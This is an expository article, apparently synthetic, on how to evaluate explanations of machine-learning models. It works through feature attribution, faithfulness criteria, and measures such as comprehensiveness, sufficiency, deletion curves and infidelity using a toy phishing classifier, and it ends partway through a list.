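# How to judge whether an explanation of a learned model is interpretable

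## Explanations of learned models and why they are hard to judge

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from data instead of hand-written rules. Many learned models are classifiers, which assign an input to a class, such as "phishing" or "legitimate" for an email, or "malicious" or "benign" for a file. The model receives the input as features, which are measurable parts of it, such as words, pixels or the permissions an app requests. A large model combines its features using so many fitted numbers that nobody can tell from them why it produced a given output. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to give the reason in a form people can understand. Researchers have developed many XAI methods, but they agree little on how to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

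Consider a small, made-up phishing classifier. It takes four features of an email, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent: L, a link whose visible address does not match its destination; U, urgent wording; N, a sender new to the recipient; and G, a company logo. Its score is

score = 0.05 + 0.80 × max(L, U) + 0.10 × N

and it flags any email that scores above 0.5. The term max(L, U) equals 1 if the email has a mismatched link, urgent wording or both, so a mismatched link adds nothing to an email that is already urgent. The logo does not enter the formula at all. An email with all four features scores 0.05 + 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.95. Real classifiers are far larger, but anyone can check an explanation of this one by arithmetic.

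### Forms of explanation

A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its importance to one output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu. The explanation is a short list of symptoms with weights, in which sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

A rationale picks out a set of features as the ones that mattered. For the email above, it might be the mismatched link and the urgent phrases, underlined. For a photograph, it might be a few patches of the image, with the rest greyed out.

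A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. The rule "Flag the email if it has a mismatched link or urgent wording" is a surrogate for the phishing classifier. It gives the same decision as the classifier on all sixteen possible emails, although it leaves out the 0.10 that a new sender adds to the score.

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) defines a counterfactual explanation as one that specifies the smallest changes to the input that would have produced a different prediction. For the email with all four features, removing only the mismatched link or only the urgent wording leaves the score at 0.95. Both must be removed for the score to fall to 0.15 and the email to get through.

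A self-explanation is a language model's own account of why it gave an answer. For example, a model that labels an email as phishing might add that the logo looked copied. The model generates this explanation as it does any other text, and the logo may have played no part in the computation that produced the label. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) raised the same worry about an earlier system, in which one model chose actions and a separate model learned to produce the kind of commentary that human players had given. Lipton noted that these explanations, "however plausible they appear", might not faithfully describe the first model's decisions.

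### How attribution methods obtain their numbers

Practitioners use feature attribution more than any other form of explanation. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of explanation methods. Of these, 70.6% had used attribution, and together they named 16 techniques. Five methods come up most often below.

- Gradients, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied to images, score each pixel by how strongly the score for a class responds to a tiny change in that pixel.
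- Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages a feature's gradient along the straight line from a neutral baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input, and multiplies the average by how far the feature moved.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, starts from the output score and passes it back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among the units that contributed and keeping the total constant.
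- LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, switches random parts of the input off, records the model's output on each altered copy, and fits a small linear model to those outputs, with copies close to the original counting for more.
- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, averages the change in the expected output when a feature becomes known, over every order in which the features could become known.

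Each method leaves a choice to its user. Integrated Gradients needs a baseline, and LIME needs a rule for what counts as close. Bach and colleagues define LRP by a set of constraints, and they point out that different algorithms can satisfy those constraints and give different results.

### Transparent models and explanations added afterwards

All five methods explain a model that already exists. Lipton contrasts such post-hoc explanations with transparency, meaning that a person can understand how the model itself works. The phishing classifier is transparent because its formula is short enough to follow. Lundberg and Lee say that the best explanation of a model like that is the model itself.

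A model can be transparent as a whole, in its separate parts or in the procedure that trained it, and it may be transparent in only some of these respects. Lipton therefore rejects the common view that linear models and decision trees are interpretable by nature. A linear model with thousands of features, or a very deep tree, can be harder to take in than a compact neural network. Even a single weight can mislead, because the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age and infancy.

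Post-hoc explanation does not reduce predictive accuracy, because it leaves the model unchanged. People also explain their own decisions this way, since nobody can inspect the workings of a brain. Lipton took the comparison as a warning, because admissions officers have credited decisions to virtues such as "leadership" when the real basis was race or gender. A method tuned to satisfy its audience could produce accounts that are just as acceptable and just as false. Still, transparent alternatives are often unavailable. Moshkovitz and colleagues observe that large language models have no interpretable-by-design form and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools.

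### Why anyone needs an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a model interpretable if it can be explained or presented "in understandable terms to a human". This definition makes interpretability depend on the audience. A clinician may prefer a fairly large model that confirms known facts, while a hospital ethicist may only want to know whether the model's decisions are fair.

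"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" argues that only some systems need explaining. Machines sort letters by postal code without giving reasons because mistakes do little harm, and aircraft collision avoidance systems do the same because they have been studied and used long enough to be trusted. The paper argues that the need arises when a problem is incompletely specified, so that something people care about is missing from the objective or the tests. An explanation gives a person the chance to notice the gap. Incomplete specification differs from uncertainty because an engineer can quantify the uncertainty in a missile's estimated position and reason with it, but can't do so for a requirement that nobody wrote down. The paper's examples include a complex system with too many possible failures to list, a lender's idea of fairness that is too abstract to encode,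 and a clinical system that optimises cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment.

Lipton explains the demand for interpretability in much the same way, citing a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. This matched the data, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had then used the model to decide who should get aggressive treatment, it would have taken away the treatment that kept their risk low.

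Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly. Explanations from LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The test accuracy did not reveal this problem because the test posts came from the same collection and had the same quirks.

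This argument supports only explanations that are true of the model. If LIME had highlighted theological vocabulary instead, its explanation would have looked better but hidden the model's fault.

### Trust and reliance

Another reason many papers give for explaining models is that people will not use what they do not trust. Lipton asks what "trust" means here. If it is confidence that the model is accurate, accuracy figures should be enough and explanations would add nothing. Trust might instead mean feeling at ease with a model, or being willing to hand over control to it. That willingness should depend on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many, since handing over control does little harm if the model fails only where people would fail too. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a model to behave reasonably once in use from trusting a single prediction enough to act on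 it.

Trust in a model is better kept separate from reliance on it, because researchers measure the two differently. Trust is a person's attitude towards the model, and experimenters usually measure it by asking. Reliance is what the person does with the model's output, measured by how often they follow it. Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong. Suppose a bank sends a customer a genuine but urgently worded notice, and the phishing classifier gives it 0.85 and flags it. An analyst who deletes the notice because of the flag has over-relied on the classifier, even if they report little trust in it on a questionnaire. People may follow a tool they distrust when they have no time to check its output.

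### The missing ground truth

Checking a classifier's predictions is simple in principle, because they can be compared with the known answers, or ground truth. An investigator can find out whether an email was phishing, but there is usually no record of why a model flagged it. The textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* states that real-world data contain no ground truth for explanations, and that only simulated data can supply something resembling one.

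When an attribution looks odd, either the model or the attribution method may be at fault, and Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could reliably distinguish the two. In one of their examples, a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, Integrated Gradients marked pixels on the leaf as well as on the insect. The network may have used the leaf, in which case the explanation is right. But a test that measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box drawn around the butterfly would still give it a lower score.

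Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish two meanings of "ground truth" in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. The term can refer to the features that determine the correct answer in the world, or to the features that influence the model. Suppose phishing emails carry copied logos more often than honest emails do. A copied logo is then evidence of phishing, but the classifier above ignores it, so an accurate explanation of the classifier has to give the logo a score of zero.

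Knowing the model completely does not remove the difficulty either. The formula of the phishing classifier is fully known, and there are still several reasonable ways to score the features of the email that has all four:

| Feature | Fall in score on removing it alone | Rise in score on adding it alone to an email with none | Average rise over all orders of adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, mismatched link | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
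| U, urgent wording | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| N, new sender | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| G, company logo | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.10 | 1.70 | 0.90 |

The last column holds the Shapley values, on which Lundberg and Lee based SHAP, calculated by starting from an email with none of the features and adding them one at a time. Whichever of L and U is added first is credited with the whole 0.80, so each gets 0.40 on average over all orders, and the column adds up to the difference between 0.95 and 0.05. All the columns are correct, and which one to use depends on the question. The zero is the right value for someone asking whether the email would have got through without its link, and the 0.80 for someone asking whether a link alone can get an email flagged.

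Some researchers have tried to settle the matter by setting conditions that any attribution should meet, but people can still disagree about which conditions to require. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among attributions that add up to the output, only Shapley values satisfy their three conditions. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that, among methods that sum gradients along a single path, only Integrated Gradients treats interchangeable features alike. The two methods can give different results. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values give half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective".

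Synthetic data partly solve this problem. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained an image classifier on silhouettes of artificial birds, removed one part at a time, such as a beak or the wings, and took the change in the model's output as the true importance of that part. Their training data already included birds with missing parts, so the model had seen images like the altered ones. They built similar tests for time series and tables of numbers, and compared nine attribution methods with the true importances on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. The best methods reached 0.38 on the silhouettes and 0.52 on the time series. On the tables, gradients scored 0.98 and LIME 0.56. The 0.98 calls for some caution because the reference for the tables was the change in output when one feature drops by a hundredth of its range, which is nearly what a gradient measures. The bird test also depends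 on its definition of importance. A model that could recognise a species from either its beak or its wings alone would show no change when one of them was removed, just as the phishing classifier shows none when it loses L or U.

### Three levels of evaluation

Researchers have to judge most explanations indirectly. Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the ways to do this into three levels by how closely they involve people and real tasks.

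In application-grounded evaluation, experts do their real task with the explanations in front of them. For example, radiologists might read X-rays with software that marks fractures, while the experimenter records whether they catch more errors than before. A demanding baseline is how much an explanation written by another person helps. This kind of study directly tests whether the explanation serves its purpose, but it needs careful design and the time of scarce, expensive experts, and its result covers only one task.

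Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or work out what change would alter the output. Lay participants are cheaper and easier to find, but the simplified task may leave out what made the real one hard. These studies also take more preparation than a satisfaction questionnaire. Stefanowski describes a survey that compared three methods for highlighting regions of animal photographs. After a pilot, the organisers restricted the images to ten familiar animals and redrew all the highlights in one graphic style, because the original formats confused people. The 148 respondents then gave 1,045 points to one method, 763 to another and 643 to the last. These points measure preference and don't show whether the networks had used the regions that people liked.

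Functionally-grounded evaluation replaces human participants with a formal measure, such as the depth of a decision tree or the change in a model's output after deleting the features an explanation ranks highest. Researchers can compute these measures for thousands of explanations without recruiting participants or getting ethics approval. But a tree of depth three is more interpretable than a tree of depth six only if people understand shallow trees better, and establishing that requires an experiment with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommend formal measures mainly for kinds of explanation that human studies have already validated, though they also allow them for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical.

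Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does, so it can be defined without reference to people. But whether a faithful explanation helps anyone depends on the person using it. For example, a counterfactual can describe a lending model exactly and still be no use to an applicant who would have to be younger to satisfy it. Moshkovitz and colleagues would treat every formal property, including stability and sparsity, as a hypothesis about what helps with a particular task, to be tested on people doing that task.

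Published work mostly evaluates explanations formally, without user studies. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer fixed questions about 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 56% of the papers as claiming to test faithfulness and 11% as including a user study. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. The sample excludes conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Practice outside published research looks no more rigorous. Of the 34 people the researchers surveyed, 35.3% had used quantitative measures, 11.8% had run a user study, and 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

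## The criteria that have been proposed

Researchers have proposed many criteria for a good explanation. Most concern one of four relations, and six criteria cover most of what has been proposed.

- Explanation and model: faithfulness belongs here, and so does stability, which is how little the explanation changes between runs, or between nearly identical inputs. Stability concerns the model because an explanation that changes while the model and the input stay almost the same may reflect chance in the explanation method.
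- Explanation by itself: simplicity is how little a person must take in to read it.
- Explanation and reader: plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks, whether or not it is faithful. Simulatability is how well someone who has the explanation can predict the model's outputs.
- Reader and task: usefulness is how much the explanation improves people's performance on a real task.

### How people explain things to one another

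Several of the lists draw on research about human explanation. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people seek, give and judge explanations, and concluded that human explanations are contrastive, selective and social.

A companion paper, *Explainable AI* (2017), gives the contrastive form of a why-question as "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is what the person expected. People often leave Q unsaid. A contrastive question is often easier to answer than a plain request for causes, because the answer needs only the difference between the two cases. Suppose an analyst asks why the phishing classifier flagged one email from a new sender and let another through. If the only difference is a mismatched link in the flagged email, the explanation needs to mention only the link. It can leave out the new sender,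 which added 0.10 to both scores.

*Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) summarises Miller's finding that explanations are selective, because the explainer picks a few causes out of many, often with some bias. They are also social, because one person passes knowledge to another, who may already know a lot or a little. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), a work of philosophy, similarly says that a good explanation suits the listener's interests and background knowledge.

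*A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020) points out that if an explanation only has to satisfy the person who hears it, it may not have to be factual. Miller's findings therefore support adding criteria about the reader, but these criteria can't replace faithfulness. Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) take this position in *XALIGN*. They cite Miller against relying on technical criteria alone, since an explanation can be "faithful to a flawed model" or stable but uninformative. They still regard faithfulness and stability as necessary.

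### Twelve properties, and how often papers test them

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) collects the properties that earlier authors wanted explanations to have and merges them into twelve, whose names all begin with "Co". The last column of the table shows which of the four relations each property falls under.

| Property | Meaning | Relation |
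|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The explanation is true of the model | Model |
| Completeness | It covers all of the model's behaviour | Model |
| Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations | Model |
| Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations | Model |
| Contrastivity | It answers "why not?" and "what if?" questions | Model and reader |
| Covariate complexity | Its features are concepts people understand, combined in simple ways | Reader |
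| Compactness | It is short | Itself |
| Composition | Its format and organisation are clear | Reader |
| Confidence | It includes a measure of certainty | None |
| Context | It suits the user's needs and expertise | Task |
| Coherence | It agrees with what people already know and believe | Reader |
| Controllability | The user can correct it or interact with it | None |

Confidence and controllability don't fit as criteria for interpretability, because confidence is a probability added alongside the explanation, and controllability requires interaction, which depends on the software that presents the explanation. Miller also doubted that probabilities help much, because people find them hard to estimate.

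Nauta and colleagues then examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable, while 58% measured something and 22% ran a user study. Only 23% of the user studies, or about 5% of all the papers, involved domain experts. Most of the papers that took measurements tested one or two of the twelve properties. 73 papers tested only one, often coherence, which an explanation can satisfy without being true of the model.

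The share of papers with measurements rose slightly over those years, while the share with user studies stayed near 20%. The later figure of 11% from Moshkovitz and colleagues covers different conferences and uses a different counting method, so the two figures can't establish a decline, but they don't suggest that user studies have become more common either.

### Shorter lists and later revisions

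In *Evaluating the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations*, Zhou, Gandomi and colleagues (2021) divide explainability into interpretability and fidelity. Interpretability consists of clarity (the explanation is unambiguous), parsimony (it is simple and compact) and broadness (it applies generally). Fidelity consists of soundness (it is correct) and completeness (it describes the entire workings of the model). Their survey found that most measures test parsimony when the explanation is a simpler model or a set of examples, and soundness when it is a feature attribution. A small decision tree and an accurate attribution may therefore both have good published scores even though no one has compared them on the same property.

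The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. The principles apply to a whole system:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended users can understand them.
- Explanation accuracy: they correctly reflect why the system produced the output, or how it works.
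- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Explanation accuracy is the same as faithfulness, and the meaningful principle concerns the reader. The other two principles do not measure an explanation's quality. For example, a phishing classifier built for English emails could meet the knowledge-limits principle by declining to judge an email in Finnish, regardless of how good its explanations were.

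Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, compared the formulas researchers use for each property and reduced the twelve properties to four: faithfulness, robustness (their word for stability), compactness and homogeneity. Homogeneity is whether a property such as faithfulness has the same value for different groups of inputs. If a lender's explanations were accurate for men and inaccurate for women, the average accuracy could hide the difference. Subhash and colleagues leave usefulness off the list because they regard it as the goal. The four properties are easy early checks on whether a method is likely to achieve it.

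*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorts the measures from 362 publications into 41 groups and proposes seven criteria: fidelity, continuity, consistency, parsimony, plausibility, coverage and efficiency. Coverage means that the method can explain every case, and efficiency includes how fast it runs and how many kinds of model it works on. The paper drops confidence, controllability, composition and context from an earlier list of twelve, partly because measuring some of them requires human participants. This keeps the list practical but removes the property closest to usefulness. Of the 41 groups, 18 directly test fidelity, 12 test plausibility and only two test consistency. Few of the measures set a threshold for a good score.

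### One word for several quantities

Subhash and colleagues found that papers use different terms for the same quantity and the same term for different quantities. What one paper calls robustness, another calls stability or even fidelity. The four surveys themselves differ:

| Criterion | Nauta and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Subhash and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
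| Faithfulness | Correctness, completeness | Soundness, completeness | Faithfulness, fidelity | Fidelity |
| Stability | Consistency, continuity | – | Robustness, sensitivity | Consistency, continuity |
| Simplicity | Compactness | Parsimony | Compactness, complexity | Parsimony |
| Plausibility | Coherence | – | Rejected as a property | Plausibility |

None of the four has a separate entry for simulatability.

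"Completeness" has at least four meanings, and the phishing classifier shows how much they differ. The earlier email with all four features scores 0.95, while an email with none scores 0.05.

- For Zhou and colleagues, a complete explanation describes the entire workings of the model. Nauta and colleagues call this reasoning-completeness. The classifier's formula has it, and the surrogate rule about links and urgent wording does not, because it omits the new sender.
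- Nauta and colleagues also define output-completeness, which is how well the explanation agrees with the model's outputs. The rule has this in full for decisions, though not for scores.
- Subhash and colleagues describe a measure from 2019 that its inventors named completeness. It compares the accuracy that someone could reach from the concepts in the explanation alone with the accuracy of the model. A list of the link, the wording and the logo would pass. The logo is irrelevant, but the measure penalises only omissions.
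- In other papers, an attribution is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for a baseline. The email's Shapley values pass, but so would an attribution that gave the whole 0.90 to the logo.

A stricter version of the last condition, which Subhash and colleagues also describe, would rule out the false attribution to the logo. It requires the numbers for every subset of features to add up to the fall in score when those features are removed. But no attribution can meet it for this email. Removing the link alone changes nothing, and neither does removing the wording alone, so each must get 0. Removing both lowers the score by 0.80, so their numbers must also add up to 0.80.

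Some disputes over how to define a criterion are substantive. Nauta and colleagues define consistency to include the requirement that two models with the same outputs for every input get the same explanation, at least from methods that use only inputs and outputs. Dembinsky and colleagues reject this requirement because two models can reach the same outputs by different reasoning. The requirement makes sense if an explanation is meant to describe a model's behaviour, but if it is meant to describe the model's internal process, some explanations would have to be false to meet the requirement.

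### Whether one criterion depends on another

Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, arrange the criteria in a hierarchy. A useful explanation must be faithful, and it must be intelligible, meaning that its reader can understand it. They argue that an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible and stable to be faithful.

The claim about plausibility is too strong. LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier gave implausible reasons, such as the word "Posting", but anyone could understand it, which is how people discovered the classifier's fault. Pinto and Paquette say that a faithful but implausible explanation is evidence of a problem with the model. Their own study also separates plausibility from simulatability. Participants see patterns of features labelled only v01 to v24 and predict whether a neural network would flag a given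 record as a student gaming an algebra tutoring program. Pinto and Paquette acknowledge that, if a model is simple enough, people might succeed without knowing what its features mean. Those participants would be able to predict the model but would have no basis for judging whether its reasons were plausible. People may still find implausible explanations harder to take in, which an experiment could test.

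Stability is not strictly necessary for faithfulness either. Suppose an email whose only feature is a mismatched link scores 0.85, and removing the link lowers the score by 0.80. Adding urgent wording leaves the score at 0.85, but removing the link then changes nothing. An attribution that reports this fall in score must therefore drop from 0.80 to 0 between two emails with the same output. In a real email of several hundred words, adding one urgent phrase would be a small change. Subhash and colleagues note more generally that a faithful explanation of a quickly changing model may itself have to change quickly. A common way to make explanations more stable is to average those of neighbouring inputs. Averaging these two would give the link 0.40, which is the wrong fall in score for both emails. Subhash and colleagues cite one study in which averaging could drastically reduce faithfulness,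 but also a proof that it increases faithfulness under certain assumptions.

Differences between runs on the same email are more suspicious. If a method estimates the same quantity as 0.40 in one run and 0.10 in the next, at least one estimate is wrong. But if it underlines the link in one run and the urgent wording in the next, both rationales may be true, since either feature is enough to get the email flagged.

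Conversely, stability and simplicity do not guarantee faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues give the example of a method that names the same concept for every input. If the phishing classifier came with the explanation "It has a company logo" for every email with a logo, that explanation would be short, perfectly stable and false. A reader might still find it plausible and wrongly expect the classifier to flag an email whose only feature is a logo. Real methods have shown a similar pattern. Subhash and colleagues report that Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet, two relatives of the gradient method for images, produce cleaner pictures than plain gradients but are less faithful to the model.

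Usefulness can also vary independently of the other criteria. An analyst who knows the rule about links and urgent wording can predict that the classifier will flag a bank's genuine, urgent notice, but can't use the rule to determine whether the notice is genuine. A false explanation that an email was flagged because of its logo might lead the analyst to look at the logo, notice that it is a poor copy and correctly delete the email.

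### Which criteria should count for most

The sharpest disagreement is over plausibility. Dembinsky and colleagues keep it as a criterion because people accept and interpret an explanation more easily when it fits their expectations. Subhash and colleagues argue that it should not count as a property of explanations. An implausible explanation either misrepresents the model, which is a failure of faithfulness, or correctly exposes a fault in the model. This is a strong argument against scoring methods by plausibility, because doing so would lower a method's score for revealing a model's faults. But plausibility still affects which explanations people believe, so it is worth measuring separately.

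Dembinsky and colleagues rank fidelity first, then consistency and continuity, then parsimony and plausibility, with coverage and efficiency as a bonus, though they allow that some applications will need a different order. Philosophers of science have suggested that explanatory virtues may have no single correct weighting, as *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* notes. Even faithfulness can mean different things for different tasks. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant with a scientist studying a model of protein interactions. The applicant needs a short list of items that would each change the decision. The scientist can tolerate a longer list with some false leads, but could miss a discovery if the list leaves something out.

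## Faithfulness to the model

So far, faithfulness has meant how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses a stricter definition, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can meet the first definition and fail the second. Suppose a second phishing classifier gives all sixteen possible emails the same scores as the original formula, but checks the link first and skips the wording if the link is mismatched. An explanation that lists urgent wording among the reasons for flagging an email with a mismatched link would misdescribe this process. The tests described below could not detect the error, because they all compare scores.

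Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's opinions should play no part in testing faithfulness. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with human annotations tests plausibility instead, because annotators mark what ought to matter. An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany the correct outputs, even though the highlights would be unrelated to the model's reasons.

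They apply the same standard to models whose designers call them interpretable. Many language models compute attention weights, which set how much each word counts when the network combines information about the words. Researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until several studies in 2019 cast doubt on their faithfulness.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness rest on three assumptions, which they set out without endorsing.

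- The model assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method is then unfaithful if it explains two such models differently. Wiegreffe and Pinter applied this test to attention by training models that imitated another model's outputs but had different attention weights. The assumption also underlies measures of how well an explanation predicts the model's outputs.
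- The prediction assumption: a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is then unfaithful if its explanations differ between similar inputs with similar outputs.
- The linearity assumption: some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest. This is the usual justification for testing an attribution by erasing the features it ranks highest.

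The phishing classifiers violate all three assumptions. The two programs give identical scores by different processes, so the model assumption fails. Adding urgent wording to an email with a mismatched link leaves its score at 0.85 but changes the link's contribution, so the prediction assumption fails. The third assumption fails because the link and the wording each make the other redundant, so their contributions aren't independent.

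Since the assumptions are so easy to break, researchers can nearly always find a case in which a given method fails. Jacovi and Goldberg think such disproofs have become unproductive, because an explanation simpler than its model loses information and so must be wrong about some inputs. (A full copy of the model would lose nothing, but nobody could read a copy of a large network.) They call for measuring how faithful a method is instead. Researchers could then show that a method is faithful enough for classifying film reviews, say, even if it fails on question answering.

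### Removing a rationale, or keeping nothing else

Two of the most common graded measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven text datasets for testing rationales. Let x be the input, R the rationale and s the probability that the model gives to the class it originally predicted for x. Then

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

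Comprehensiveness measures how much removing the rationale lowers the model's confidence in its prediction, so high values are good. Sufficiency measures how much removing everything else lowers that confidence, so low values are good, despite the name. Either value can be negative, which means the model became more confident after the deletion.

The email with all four features scores 0.95. Removing a feature from it means setting that feature to 0.

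| Rationale | Score without it | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Score with nothing else | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.95 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| N | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| L and U | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| L and N | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0 |

Sufficiency ranks the mismatched link far above the new sender, but comprehensiveness reverses that order because the link and the urgent wording can replace each other. The two measures still disagree when the rationale contains two features. Comprehensiveness ranks the link with the urgent wording above the link with the new sender, while sufficiency ranks them the other way round.

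Attributions have the same problem. The link in the email has a Shapley value of 0.40, tied for the highest, yet removing only the link does not change the model's output.

Features that can replace one another are common outside made-up classifiers. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, point out that if a credit record contains two copies of the same indicator of late payment, neither adds any evidence of default once a lender knows the other. In simulated credit data, they measured how much evidence each part of a declined applicant's record added when the rest was known. On average, these amounts added up to a little over half of the total evidence. Late payments, credit inquiries and heavy borrowing carry much of the same information, which could explain the gap, though such gaps can have other causes.

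DeYoung and colleagues score an attribution on their two measures by taking the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words as separate rationales and averaging the results. They compared LIME, gradients and attention weights. LIME did best on both measures on six of the seven datasets. The comparison somewhat favored LIME because, like the measures, it works by removing parts of the input.

Whether gradients or attention scored better depended on the measure. On five datasets, gradients had better comprehensiveness and attention had better sufficiency, although the differences in sufficiency were 0.015 or less. The measures conflicted more on e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Attention beat random importance scores on comprehensiveness (0.105 to 0.081) but did worse than them on sufficiency (0.583 to 0.487, where lower is better).

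### Deletion and insertion curves

For images, *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) uses the whole ranking of pixels instead of picking cut-off points. A deletion curve plots the probability of the predicted class as the experimenter removes pixels, starting with the most important. A good ranking makes the curve drop quickly, leaving a small area under it. For an insertion curve, the experimenter starts with a heavily blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area.

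Petsiuk and colleagues preferred these curves to checking whether the highlighted pixels fall inside a hand-drawn box around the object. That check penalizes an explanation for marking the background even when the model relied on it, as with the butterfly on its leaf.

The deletion test replaced removed pixels with a constant colour, since a good classifier can guess the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. The insertion test used the blurred image for missing pixels, because a sharp-edged patch on a plain background can itself look like an object. An oval patch, for instance, might look like a balloon. Either choice can produce images unlike anything in the model's training data.

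The two curves can disagree as well. Here are two rankings of the email's features, with the score after each step:

| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Average (low is good) | Scores during insertion | Average (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, U, N, G | 0.95, 0.95, 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.05, 0.85, 0.85, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.73 |
| L, N, U, G | 0.95, 0.95, 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.05, 0.85, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.75 |

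Deletion favours ranking the two interchangeable features first and second, because the score drops sharply only when both are removed. With insertion, the new sender is a better choice for second place, because adding the other interchangeable feature doesn't raise the score once the first is present.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found a related pattern in images. Sharply focused maps did better on deletion. Spread-out maps did better on insertion because they bring in useful secondary detail sooner. The paper favours deletion because its early steps stay close to the real image, whereas insertion begins from an arbitrary blank. This reason is sensible, but the paper's own method led on deletion, while RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, did especially well on insertion.

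### Infidelity

The measures so far use at most the order of an attribution's numbers. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, test the numbers themselves. Let φ be the attribution and I a change to the input, drawn at random from a distribution that the experimenter chooses. Then

infidelity = average of [φ · I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

The product φ · I is the fall in score that the attribution predicts for the change, and s(x) − s(x − I) is the actual fall. An infidelity of 0 means that every prediction was exact. When the change removes features from the phishing email, φ · I is the sum of the numbers for the removed features.

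Two possible attributions for that email are the Shapley values (0.40, 0.40, 0.10, 0) and the falls in score when each feature is removed alone (0, 0, 0.10, 0). If the experimenter removes one feature at a time, choosing each equally often, the Shapley values for the link and the wording are wrong by 0.40 each. Their infidelity is (0.16 + 0.16) / 4 = 0.08, while the other attribution has an infidelity of 0. If the experimenter always removes all four features at once, the score falls by 0.90. The Shapley values predict this exactly, but the other attribution predicts a fall of 0.10, so its infidelity is 0.80² = 0.64.

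Yeh and colleagues proved that this dependence is general. Which method minimises infidelity follows from the chosen changes:

- For tiny changes to single features, the gradient comes out best.
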